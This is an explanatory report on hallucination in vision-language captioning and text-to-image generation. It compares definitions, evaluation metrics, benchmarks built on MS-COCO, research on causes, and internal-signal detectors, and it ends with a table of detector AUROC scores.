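# Hallucination in image-to-text and text-to-image generation: how the two differ and how each is measured

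## What are the two tasks, and what counts as a hallucination in each?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that looks plausible but disagrees with the model's input or with established facts. In image-to-text generation, a model receives an image, often with a question about it, and writes text. Its caption may mention a bench that isn't in the photograph. In text-to-image generation, a model draws a picture from a written prompt, and can hallucinate by drawing a triangular clock when the prompt was "an oval clock". Both kinds of model are in everyday use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, so a fault in one image per thousand would mean 4 million faulty images a week.

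### From an image to text

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes three parts of a typical VLM. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

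The encoder usually starts by cutting the image into small squares called patches. In three Gemma models described in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 patches, and the encoder computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to produce a 16-by-16 grid of 256 visual tokens. (A token is the unit that a language model reads and writes, normally a word or a piece of one.) Each visual token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a small detail such as a digit on a distant sign may share a token with everything around it. Finer grids keep more detail but require more computation. In the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) describes this trade-off as common to all vision-language models.

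The language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. In Vo's notation, with v for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the text:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

Each new word thus depends on both the picture and the words before it, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the picture has more influence. After "a man riding a", some words are likely regardless of what the photograph shows.

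In image captioning, the model describes a picture. In visual question answering (VQA), it also receives a question, such as "How many people are on the boat?", and outputs an answer. Researchers use VQA to test VLMs, and they also use VLMs that can do VQA to check the output of other models.

### From text to an image

In an image generator, a text encoder, which is a separate network such as CLIP or T5, first turns the prompt into vectors. The next step depends on the type of generator. *Infinity* (2024), a ByteDance paper on a generator of the same name, divides the field into two main approaches.

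During training, a diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been added to real images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, where features of the partly denoised image interact with the text vectors. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that each step therefore moves the image towards the description. Early systems worked directly on pixels. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) traces the later move to latent space, a compressed version of the image that needs less computation and that a decoder turns back into the full picture.

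Many newer generators use flow matching, a relative of diffusion. In the method described in *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, connects a noise sample x₀ to a real image x₁, and the network is trained to predict the line's direction, x₁ − x₀. Straighter paths need fewer steps, so flow matching can generate an image in a handful of passes through the network, while early diffusion models needed hundreds.

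Autoregressive generators are closer to language models. They represent an image as tokens and predict these in sequence, from coarse to fine in more recent designs. *Infinity* first predicts a rough map of the whole picture, then predicts corrections at rising resolution, each based on the prompt and all the coarser maps. Mistakes in the rough maps spread to the finer ones and grow. The developers corrupted some of the maps during training so that the network learned to repair earlier errors.

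The two approaches are also merging. Wu and colleagues describe hybrids, in which an autoregressive model plans what to draw and a diffusion or flow model renders it, as a prominent direction at the frontier. The makers of the strongest commercial generators disclose little about their architecture, so outsiders mostly have to infer how they work. Whatever the method, a generator has to fill the entire frame, and a ten-word prompt specifies very little of it, so most of the picture is invented.

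### From a useful effect to a fault

Computer vision first used the word "hallucination" for something desirable. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) wanted to enlarge the tiny faces that surveillance cameras record, a task known as super-resolution. Their program matched each spot in the small image to the most similar one at the same position in a library of shrunken portraits, then copied the fine changes of brightness from the sharp version of that portrait. It then computed a large image that fitted both the copied detail and the small original. From a few slightly shifted shots of 12 by 16 pixels, it produced a face of 96 by 128, with sixty-four times as many pixels, and they described the additional pixels as "in effect, hallucinated."

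With about 5,000 training samples, the method almost never did worse than a standard interpolation method on the 100 test faces. It did worse on 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, because it had learned how faces usually look. Baker and Kanade stated that the enlargement added no new information, but they expected that a person asked to recognise the face would answer with much more confidence after seeing the large version. Today that expectation reads as a warning as much as a recommendation, since part of the confidence would rest on eyebrows and lips for which the input held little evidence. Two years later, their paper *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002) used "hallucination algorithm" as the technique's name and applied the technique to printed text as well.

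By 2018, "hallucination" was being used to describe an error. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, used it for captions that name objects the scene does not contain. In their opening example, a model wrote that a woman was talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The model supplied what usually goes with the scene, much as earlier models had done when sharpening faces, but people now wanted a report on one particular photograph. Counting only 80 kinds of everyday object, Rohrbach and colleagues found an invented object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions on their main test set, depending on the model. Those models were small recurrent networks that came before today's VLMs, so the figures don't describe current systems, but the choice to count invented objects and not omissions has lasted longer. Rohrbach and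 colleagues accepted that leaving out an important object is also a failure, but a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list everything.

Text-to-image research was the last to adopt the word "hallucination", which was once used as praise for programs that invented pixels. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes how, as image generators improved, researchers began to apply the word to pictures that do not match their prompts.

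### One definition for both directions

Chen and colleagues propose a definition that covers both tasks, and this report uses it. They define a hallucination as any inconsistency between what a model generates and either its input or established knowledge about the world. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the input, which is the image for a VLM and the prompt for an image generator. A factuality hallucination conflicts with world knowledge. In their examples of factuality hallucinations, a VLM mistakes the Louvre in Paris for the Egyptian pyramids, and an image generator draws a mountain landscape for a prompt that should lead to the pyramids. The two types can overlap, since a wrong name for a building is arguably also a wrong description of the picture.

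They divide faithfulness errors into three levels, by how much of the picture one has to consider to see the error. Earlier schemes sorted errors into object category, attribute and relationship, which left no place for a mistake about the whole scene. The examples in the table are from Chen and colleagues.

| Level | What is wrong | Image-to-text example | Text-to-image example |
|---|---|---|---|
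| Object | The type, number or location of objects | The image shows apples; the text calls them peaches | The prompt asks for peaches; the picture shows pears |
| Attribute | The object is right, but its colour, shape, posture or direction is not | The text gets a clock's material, shape and colour wrong | The prompt asks for an oval clock; the picture shows a triangular one |
| Scene | The objects are right, but their relations, the event or the setting is not | The text places one thing to the right of another; in the image it is to the left | The prompt asks for one object to the right of another; the picture puts a computer mouse above a book |

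The scheme is attractive because its rows look alike in both directions, which lets researchers compare results they would otherwise treat as separate subjects. However, its levels locate an error in the picture without distinguishing between a contradiction (the output conflicts with the input), an omission (something in the input is missing from the output) and an addition (the output contains something the input neither states nor shows). Peaches in place of apples are a contradiction, and the bench is an addition. Other researchers define text-to-image hallucination in ways that treat these cases differently.

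### Claims, verifiers and scores

To measure hallucination, researchers have to break the output or the prompt into claims, which are single statements that can be checked. "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" contains at least four: there is a woman, she is talking on a phone, there is a bench, and she is sitting on it. A verifier then decides whether the image supports each claim. The verifier may be a person, a program that compares words with a list of labels, or another AI model. In FaithScore, a 2023 method that Chen and colleagues describe, a language model splits a VLM's answer into "atomic facts", and a second model judges each fact against the image.

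The usual scores come from counting the verdicts. Suppose the photograph shows a woman, a phone, a handbag and a car, and the caption names a woman, a phone and a bench. The woman and the phone are true positives (TP), the bench is a false positive (FP), and the handbag and the car are false negatives (FN).

- Precision is the share of what the caption asserts that is correct: TP / (TP + FP), here 2/3.
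- Recall is the share of what the caption could have covered that it did cover: TP / (TP + FN), here 2/4.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.57. It is low whenever either of them is low.

A shorter caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", would have perfect precision and the same recall of one half. A model can therefore appear to invent nothing just by writing less, so a precision figure means little unless the reader also knows how much the model tried to describe. For a generated picture, the claims normally come from the prompt, and a picture that satisfies eight claims out of ten has a recall of 0.8. Tests made of yes-or-no questions often also report accuracy, the share of all answers that are right.

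These scores are only as good as the verifier, so researchers also measure how well a verifier agrees with people, or people with each other. Raw agreement flatters when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges each mark 90 of 100 claims as supported, and they agree on 88. Two judges who gave the same number of each verdict at random would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is only 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33, despite the high raw agreement.

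### Why the same 80 objects keep coming back

Checking for hallucinations requires knowing what is in the picture, and much of this research gets that information from one collection, MS-COCO (Common Objects in Context). Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) presented it in *Microsoft COCO*, with 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes and 2.5 million labelled objects. They wanted cluttered scenes rather than pictures of single objects, so they searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car". They took candidate categories from an older dataset, from frequent words for visible things, and from children aged four to eight, who named every object they could see. They voted on the 272 candidates and dropped those for which they could not easily find 5,000 examples, which left 91. Of these, 80 appear in the collection's segmentation challenge, where each object has an exact outline, and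 these 80 became the standard set. The images also have captions written by people, five per image according to *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

MS-COCO is especially useful for studying hallucination because its labels also indicate which objects are absent. Eight workers checked each image for every group of categories. A category counted as present if any one of them marked it, and later stages removed false alarms. If MS-COCO lists no bench in an image, eight people looked and none of them reported one, so a simple program can mark the word "bench" in a caption as an invention without new human work. The captions also provide ready-made prompts for image generators. Of the 38 benchmark entries in the survey by Chen and colleagues, 18 draw at least partly on MS-COCO (14 of the 27 for image-to-text and 4 of the 11 for text-to-image).

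The MS-COCO categories cover countable things and leave out sky, street and grass, so a check against them misses an invented snowfield. Their names also don't always match ordinary speech. MS-COCO labels dining tables, for example, but Rohrbach and colleagues note that people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which have no such label. A program that used only the labels would wrongly count these as hallucinations, so they also checked captions against the human descriptions. The images have also been public since 2014, so a VLM's training data may well include them. For this reason, Hal-Eval, one benchmark in the survey, compared MS-COCO images with pictures from elsewhere on the web. Some models, including the open VLM LLaVA, hallucinated more on the pictures from elsewhere.

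## Why does the same mismatch mean different things in the two directions?

For both captions and generated pictures, a verifier usually checks whether the image supports the text. In *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) use one procedure for both. They pair an image v with a text x, break x into claims, and label each claim as hallucinatory or not. The text x is the model's response when the model writes a caption or answer, and the user's request when it generates a picture.

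The procedure is the same in both directions: it finds the share of the text's claims that the image supports. This share measures precision in image-to-text generation, where the claims are what the model said, but recall in text-to-image generation, where they are what the user asked for.

### One pair, read both ways

Suppose a text names a dog, a ball and a cat, and an image shows a dog, a ball, a bench, a tree and a person. Let T be the set of things in the text and V the set of things in the image. The dog and the ball are in both, so

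|T ∩ V| / |T| = 2/3

and the unsupported share is 1/3, no matter which of the two came first.

If a VLM wrote the text as a caption, it invented the cat, and someone who can't see the photograph will believe there is a cat in it. The caption also leaves out the bench, the tree and the person, but few readers would call that a mistake. If the text was a prompt, the generator left out a cat the user asked for. It also added the bench, the tree and the person, but the score doesn't count additions, so it would stay at 2/3 however many more objects the generator added.

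Dividing by the number of things in the image gives |T ∩ V| / |V| = 2/5, and the meaning of this number also depends on the direction. It is recall for the caption (the share of visible things that the caption mentions) and precision for the picture (the share of visible things that the prompt requested). This precision is a poor measure of faults in a picture, because a dog and a ball on a blank background would get a perfect score.

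The two kinds of model can also raise their scores in opposite ways. A captioner receives V and chooses T, so it can improve its precision by writing less. An image generator receives T and chooses V. It can't shorten the request, but it can add objects, which never lowers its recall and sometimes raises it. Given "The man picked up the bat", a generator could include both the animal and the sports implement, and a verifier checking for a bat would pass the image whichever meaning was intended.

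| Type of mismatch | Image-to-text | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The dog is brown and the caption calls it white: an error, which lowers precision | The prompt asks for a white dog and the picture shows a brown one: an error, which lowers recall |
| Omission | The caption doesn't mention the bench: usually acceptable, and precision stays the same | The picture has no cat although the prompt asks for one: an error, which lowers recall |
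| Addition | The caption mentions a cat that isn't there: an error, which lowers precision | The picture includes a bench that the prompt doesn't mention: sometimes an error, but recall stays the same |

Only contradictions count as errors in both directions, and whether a mismatch is a contradiction depends on how the verifier divides up the content. Pears in place of peaches contradict the claim "the fruit are peaches". But if the verifier works from a list of objects, the missing peaches are an omission and the pears are an addition.

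The image-to-text column also assumes that the text is meant to describe what is visible. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) points out that museums and accessibility guidelines distinguish descriptions from captions. A description of one portrait might mention a former First Lady who is seated and looking at the viewer, while its caption gives Michelle Obama's full name, year of birth and birthplace. A year of birth isn't visible in a portrait, so a verifier that used only the picture would reject a true and useful caption. AI researchers mostly use "caption" for both, but the benchmarks discussed here test descriptions.

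### When a caption becomes a prompt

Image generators learn from pairs of images and captions, and a VLM often writes those captions, so one model's output becomes the other's input. If the VLM hallucinates a cat, the generator trains on a caption that mentions a cat and an image without one. If the VLM leaves out a bench, the generator trains on an image with a bench that the caption doesn't mention.

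*Precision or Recall?* (Cheng, Patel and Yang, 2024) tested whether missing or wrong details in training captions harm an image generator more. The researchers started with about 8,000 images that had human-written captions for the whole image and for regions of it. To vary recall, they added between zero and three region descriptions to each caption. To vary precision, they replaced a share of the sentences with versions altered by a language model, most of which were still largely accurate but had a few wrong details. They then fine-tuned the generator PixArt-α on each mixture and scored from 0 to 1 how well it handled colours, shapes, textures and relations in new prompts.

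Captions with no altered sentences and no region descriptions gave an average score of 0.320. Captions with three region descriptions but only altered sentences gave 0.300, although they contained almost three times as many nouns. The extra descriptions helped most when the text was unreliable. They raised the average by 0.062 when every sentence was altered, and by 0.028 when none was. These are small differences from one generator of that period, but the conclusion is still in use. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, a ByteDance paper, cite it as a reason to favour precision when they score training captions. Their measure is F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives precision more weight:

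F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The dog-and-ball caption, with precision 2/3 and recall 2/5, has an F1 of 0.50 and an F0.5 of 0.59.

### A picture has to settle what the words leave open

A caption can leave out details that a picture has to show. "A dog" is a complete and accurate caption for a photograph of a brown terrier on wet grass at dusk, but a picture of "a dog" has to give the animal a size, a coat, a posture and a place to stand. Linguists call a text underspecified when it leaves such details open. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that descriptions and pictures are both incomplete but leave out different things. A photograph doesn't give anyone's name or date of birth, and a sentence rarely gives the direction of the light.

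They sort what a prompt leaves open into several groups:

- Some details go unmentioned because everyone assumes them. People in pictures normally wear clothes, and carpets have a texture.
- Some words are vague, so a generator asked for a person with a toy has to choose the toy.
- Some details depend on place. "A man counting money in a car" doesn't say which currency it is or which side the steering wheel is on.
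- Some objects are implied. A monkey cutting a cake needs something to cut with.
- The picture itself needs a style, a viewpoint and a frame, and a photographic one also needs a depth of focus.

When a prompt describes people, the generator has to fill in more details, and more sensitive ones. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) studies how diffusion models do this, using prompts that deliberately leave out attributes such as gender, age, ethnicity, hair colour and the number of people. A generator can't draw a realistic face without filling in at least some of these.

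Hutchinson and colleagues suggest two ways to handle an ambiguous prompt. In "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture should be as vague as the prompt, ideally fitting every situation the words fit and no others. A generator can get closer to this by blurring the background, turning a figure away from the viewer or drawing stick figures. That would suit a diagram, but someone who asked for a photograph of a boss probably wants to see a face. This approach also can't help with a word like "bat", since no ordinary picture is halfway between the animal and the sports implement. In "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a set of images that covers the possible readings, so a request for "a boss" produces many different people. Hutchinson and colleagues expect this to be easier to implement, but someone still has to decide which possibilities belong in the set.

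A generated image always includes details that its prompt didn't specify. Captions can avoid adding anything to what the image shows, so a definition of hallucination that works for them can't simply be reversed for image generation.

### Three definitions for text-to-image

The broadest approach counts any unmet requirement as a hallucination. The survey by Chen and colleagues takes this approach by including every discrepancy between the picture and the prompt. The claim-by-claim procedure described above does the same in practice, since its claims come from the user's request. In the example, the missing cat is a hallucination, but the bench is not because no claim mentions it.

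This definition is easy to apply because the prompt supplies the list of things to check. But people wouldn't ordinarily say that someone hallucinated because they failed to see a cat. The definition also depends on distinguishing what the prompt requires from what it only mentions. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*. A verifier that turns each noun into a requirement will reward a picture with a tiger. The user asked only for a fierce coach, so high recall of the prompt's words is a sign of failure here.

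Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, take nearly the opposite view. In their position paper, a missing or wrongly drawn request is an alignment error and not a hallucination. They reserve "hallucination" for content that goes beyond the prompt because of the model's biases, and they distinguish three types:

- In object hallucination, the model adds things. A bowl of apples also contains oranges, or a horse comes with a rider.
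- In attribute hallucination, it supplies properties. "A doctor" is consistently a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" is always tall, tiered and white.
- In relation hallucination, it connects things that the prompt only lists. The man walks the dog on a leash, and the child reads the book.

This meaning is closer to how people use the word for captions, where it also refers to content that comes from the model's expectations and not from the input. It draws attention to errors that recall can't detect. Kasaei and Rohban describe alignment as a lower bound on performance, because it checks that the requested things are there, and hallucination as an upper bound, because it limits what else may appear. The two are better understood as separate measurements than as mathematical bounds, because a picture can have any recall together with any number of additions.

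Lim, Choi and Shim (2024), in *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*, give a third definition, under which image hallucination occurs when a picture fails to reflect factual information, including facts missing from the prompt. For example, a picture of a molecule with the wrong number of hydrogen atoms counts even if the prompt only names the molecule. In another of their examples, the prompt is for comb-pattern pottery from 8000 BCE, and the generated pot has a pattern that fits the words but also has small circles and decorations that the real pottery lacks. This definition suits textbook illustrations, the source of their prompts, but it doesn't help much with imaginary scenes, such as a purple elephant on the moon.

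The definitions disagree about most cases:

| Case | Unmet requirement | Bias-driven content beyond the prompt | Failure to depict facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for a cat and the picture has none | Yes | No | No |
| The picture adds a bench | No | Only if a bias of the model put it there | No |
| "A doctor" always produces a man | No | Yes | Not in any single picture |
| A molecule has the wrong number of atoms, which the prompt doesn't give | No | Only if a bias of the model caused it | Yes |

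A report that a generator "hallucinates in 20% of images" could therefore mean several unrelated things. If one generator tends to leave things out and another tends to add them, which one ranks higher could depend on which errors are counted.

### Can the bias definition be right if every picture adds something?

Kasaei and Rohban also define their types formally. If the prompt names a set of objects O, and the picture contains a non-empty set O′ that shares no members with O, O′ is object hallucination. If the prompt gives an object no attributes, any attribute that the prompt doesn't imply is attribute hallucination. If the prompt names two objects but no relation between them, any relation that doesn't follow from the prompt is relation hallucination.

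If these formulas are read literally, almost every image fails the test, so it can't be used to distinguish good generators from bad ones. A bowl of apples needs something to stand on, and the table is in O′. The doctor must have some apparent age. The man and the dog must be in some position relative to each other, whatever the model does with the leash.

The examples suggest a better reading, in which hallucination is a property of a model's output over many images and can't be detected from a single one. They use words such as "consistently" and "always", and the definition in words requires the content to be driven by bias, though none of this appears in the formulas. One picture of a male doctor is weak evidence of bias, because the generator had to draw the doctor as some gender. Ten in a row is much stronger evidence, since a model that drew men and women equally often would produce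 ten men with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

There is good evidence for such habits. *DIMCIM* (2025) describes a latent diffusion model that draws refrigerators in few colours when the prompt doesn't mention colour but readily produces others on request, so its default range is narrower than what it can draw. Different generators can also share a default. In examples from *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), four generators responded to neutral prompts with a male politician, a thin woman trying on a dress and a Western pub.

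Even so, calling these habits hallucinations causes two problems. First, to say that a model draws too many male doctors, one needs to know the right share. It could be half, the actual share in the user's country, or the share in the world, and Kasaei and Rohban don't choose. Second, their definition separates errors that may have the same cause. If a user asks for a green wedding cake and gets a white one, the model may well have followed the same habit that makes its cakes white when no color is specified. They would call the white cake misalignment if the user had asked for green, and hallucination if the user hadn't specified a color.

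Researchers need to measure content that the prompt didn't specify. But bias in a model's defaults is better measured across many images and reported as a separate result than counted as a fault in each image.

### What separates a neutral completion from a hallucination?

Benchmark designers disagree about whether a single image should lose marks for showing things its prompt doesn't mention. In the ByteDance paper, the instructions for one AI judge say that it may accept such additions but must penalise anything that contradicts or omits a requirement. Another set of instructions in the paper, for filtering training data, gives the example of a picture of a cat on a sofa, which still counts as a match for a prompt for a cat. By contrast, a rubric in *FRABench and UFEval* (2025) lowers the score for both missing and extra objects, so the same picture could lose marks for the sofa.

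*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) also penalises additions, with an error label for invented elements that the prompt didn't request. The policy is easier to defend in this benchmark because the judge also sees a reference photograph. If the prompt describes a real photograph in detail, an object that appears in neither the text nor the photograph is hard to justify. With a ten-word prompt and no photograph, a judge has much less evidence for deciding whether an added object is an error.

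A text-to-image generator has to settle some details that the prompt leaves open, but it can leave out extra objects. The instructions in *T-DIG* (2026), a paper on varying generated images, show how to identify these open details. The prompt "a red chair beside a table" fixes the chair's colour, even if every picture gets it wrong, and leaves the table's colour open. For an open detail, a single picture can use any value that fits the prompt and the facts, and only a pattern across many pictures can show a bias.

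Objects that the generator could have left out need a different test. Some follow from the scene, like the monkey's knife, or a plane at an airport, which Huang and colleagues don't count as a failure. Others conflict with what the user evidently wanted, even if the prompt doesn't forbid them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the example of a minimalist image, which unnecessary objects can spoil. Its training method therefore uses two separate scores, the share of requested content that is present and the share of constraints on unwanted content that the picture meets. This avoids the fire engine problem, since adding too much can lower the second score even when the first is perfect.

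One could also ask whether there is a reason for the added detail. The ByteDance system uses a language model to expand short prompts into detailed plans, and its developers filter that model's training examples. They want a stated reason for every imagined detail, and they describe unexplained specifics as a form of hallucination. The reason may come from the prompt's wording, common knowledge, the setting or a creative aim, such as a coral pink shirt to make a family meal look warmer. A creative aim could justify almost any detail, so the filter tests whether the plan gives a reason, not whether the user would accept it. This test can't be applied to a finished picture, which doesn't come with reasons.

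Prompt expansion also makes it less clear what the input is. Suppose the user writes "a dog, a ball and a cat", and a language model expands this to a scene in a park with a bench. If the generator draws the bench, it is faithful to the text it received, but the bench is still an addition to what the user wrote. Huang and colleagues tested three commercial generators that rewrite prompts internally, and only one of them, Ideogram, returned the rewritten text. With the other two, an outsider can't tell whether an extra object came from the rewriting or the drawing, and can only compare the picture with the original prompt. That comparison is the one that matters to a user, but developers can't tell from it which part to fix.

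In the dog example, the bench and the tree are plausible completions, because the dog has to be somewhere and a park is an ordinary place for it. The person is harder to judge. A distant walker changes little, but someone about to throw the ball turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a pet and its owner. If the prompt had specified no people, either person would contradict it, and a verifier could mark the error without guessing what the user wanted.

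## Why do the two kinds of model make different errors?

A VLM typically errs by adding things, because it can always write another plausible word, whether or not the photograph supports it. Image generators more often omit or contradict part of the prompt, because a single picture has to satisfy the whole prompt at once. Researchers look for the causes mainly by changing one thing, such as replacing the photograph with a blank one, and checking whether the error remains.

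### Why does a VLM name things that aren't there?

Developers usually train the language model inside a VLM on a large amount of text before connecting it to a vision encoder, so it starts with strong associations between words that often appear together. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found that the captioning models with the most hallucinations tended to make errors driven by such associations.

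Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, ran a more direct test on six open VLMs, from LLaVA-1.5 to Gemma 4. They took captions that the VLMs had written for MS-COCO photographs, replaced each photograph with a plain grey image, and checked whether the VLM still predicted the hallucinated word at the same point in the caption. If it did, the earlier words were enough to produce the error. If the prediction changed, the photograph had probably contributed, for example because the encoder had represented an unclear shape badly. The test doesn't fully separate the two causes, because the earlier words were written from the real photograph and still carry information about it.

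Many of these expectations concern objects that often occur together. A 2023 statistical analysis by Zhou and colleagues, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, linked invented objects to three factors: frequent co-occurrence with other objects, the model's low confidence while writing, and a late position in the text. These are correlations, and they can't show whether the model learned its expectations from text or from images, because benches and parks appear together in both.

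A common explanation for why invented objects tend to appear late in captions is that a VLM relies less on the image as its text grows. Researchers have tested this by examining the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token, including each visual token, contributes to the next one. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) measured these weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 photographs. Attention to the image fell as captions grew, but it fell for both real and invented objects. Averaged over all positions, attention to the image was higher when the model named real objects, but at most individual positions it was as high or higher for invented ones.

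This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern reverses when groups are combined. Suppose real objects receive 10 units of attention early in a caption and 5 late, while invented objects receive 11 and 6. If 80% of the real objects come early but only 20% of the invented ones do, real objects average 9 units and invented ones 7, even though invented objects receive more at each position. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at equal positions, the difference almost vanished. Falling attention may still make errors more likely in general, but it doesn't explain why a model gets one late object right and another wrong.

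A VLM can also attend strongly to the image and still be wrong. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. It wasn't, but the model answered yes with a probability of 0.58, and its attention to the image was highest at the layer that produced the wrong answer. For a set of wrong answers, they worked out what the model would have answered from each layer. The layer with the most attention to the image gave the right answer only 7.7% of the time. The layer where attention varied most smoothly across the image gave it 43% of the time, which they interpret as a correct answer that later layers overrode. But every question in the set has a yes-or-no answer, so a layer with no preference would be right about half the time. The results therefore show that strong attention doesn't prevent errors, but are weaker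 evidence that the model ever had the right answer.

Chen and colleagues suggest another reason why errors come late: VLMs usually mention large, obvious things first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, until last. To test this, the researchers asked the VLMs to describe the smallest or hardest-to-see things first. Invented objects then appeared much earlier in the captions, although the size of the effect varied between VLMs. The length of the text therefore can't be the only cause. Asking for barely visible things may also have encouraged the VLMs to invent objects.

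### Why does an image generator miss or mix up parts of a prompt?

In 2023, Chefer and colleagues found that when the diffusion model Stable Diffusion left out a requested object, the word for that object had often received little cross-attention anywhere in the image. Their method, Attend-and-Excite, identified the object word with the weakest peak in attention during denoising and adjusted the unfinished image to strengthen that peak. Requested objects then went missing less often, and colours more often ended up on the right objects. Because changing the attention reduced the errors, this is stronger evidence that weak attention causes them than a correlation alone would be, at least for generators of that time.

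Generators have since improved more at giving objects the right colours than at placing them correctly. *InfiHall-Bench* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2027) compares Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Infinity-8B, the largest model in the Infinity family, on a 2023 benchmark scored from 0 to 1. The colour score rose from 0.630 to 0.921, while the score for spatial relations rose from 0.089 to 0.368.

Crowded prompts still lead to omissions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Zekas and colleagues, 2026) presents XTC-Bench, a benchmark that turns 2,000 photographs into detailed prompts with an average of 8 to 10 objects each. Software then lists the contents of each generated picture and matches them with the original list. It found 89% of the requested objects in pictures from GPT-Image-1.5, and 79% and 62% in those from two open models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro. For the objects it found, every open model scored above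 0.84 out of 1 on the relations between them. When missing objects also counted as failures, the best open model scored only 0.67. Most of the failed relations therefore came from objects the software couldn't find, not from objects in the wrong place. Some of those objects may have been in the picture but listed under another name, since the software matched only identical category names.

A diffusion model can also blend things that were separate in its training data. Aithal and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), where a mode is a cluster of similar training examples. They trained small models on artificial images in which each kind of shape appeared at most once, and the models produced some images with the same shape twice. Between two clusters, the direction in which denoising should move a sample changes abruptly.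 A neural network learns a smoother change, so some samples end up in the gap between the clusters. Extra fingers on a hand may have a similar origin. The models were not given prompts, so the experiments explain impossible pictures better than pictures that contradict a prompt.

Infinity has a further problem because it draws from coarse to fine. Qiao and colleagues inspected the intermediate stages of pictures that went wrong and report that finer scales rarely repair errors made at coarser ones, a pattern they call scale-wise persistence. One prompt asked for a man on a sidewalk carrying a folded chair behind a bicycle. By the fifth scale, a grid of only 12 by 12, the sidewalk, the man and the bicycle were in place, but the man seemed to be pushing or riding the bicycle and wasn't clearly carrying a chair. The finer scales sharpened this picture without correcting it. The scale at which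 an error becomes fixed varies, and the finding rests on examples rather than a count of how many errors the model repaired.

Infinity's developers trained it to repair corrupted maps, but a man riding a bicycle is a coherent picture, so the only sign of an error is the conflict with the prompt.

Scale-wise persistence may not be the main reason for layout errors, since a generator that works differently has similar weaknesses. In the comparison by Qiao and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model that revises the whole picture at every step, scored 93 out of 100 for the overall scene and 54 for spatial relations. Infinity-8B scored 96 and 57. Either diffusion models also settle the layout early, or both kinds of generator have trouble with something else, such as turning a sentence about positions into a plan.

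### Which internal signals can reveal a VLM's error?

A detector based on internal signals needs no second model to check the picture, because the VLM already computes these signals as it generates text. The simplest detectors use token probability. They score each word as −log p, where p is the probability the VLM gave it, so an unlikely word gets a high score. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. Other detectors add up attention weights or compare the network's hidden states, which are the vectors it computes for each word and part of the image.

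Chen and colleagues compared seven such detectors and a baseline that scored each object only by how late it appeared in the caption, ignoring the image and the meaning of the words. They reported AUROC, the percentage chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen invented object higher than a randomly chosen real one, which is 50 for guessing.

| Detector | What it uses | Average AUROC over six VLMs |
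|---|---|---|
| Negative log likelihood | Probability of the chosen word | 70.3 |
| Entropy | Spread of probability over all words | 71.9 |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity between the hidden states of the word and the image | 73.2 |
| Internal Confidence | How well the image's hidden states alone predict the object | 76.2 |
| GLSim | Similarity of the word's hidden state to those of the image and the end of the prompt | 79.5 |
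| PAS | Attention from the word to the earlier caption | 81.2 |
| SVAR | Attention from the word to the image | 81.3 |
| Position only | Number of tokens before the object | 79.7 |

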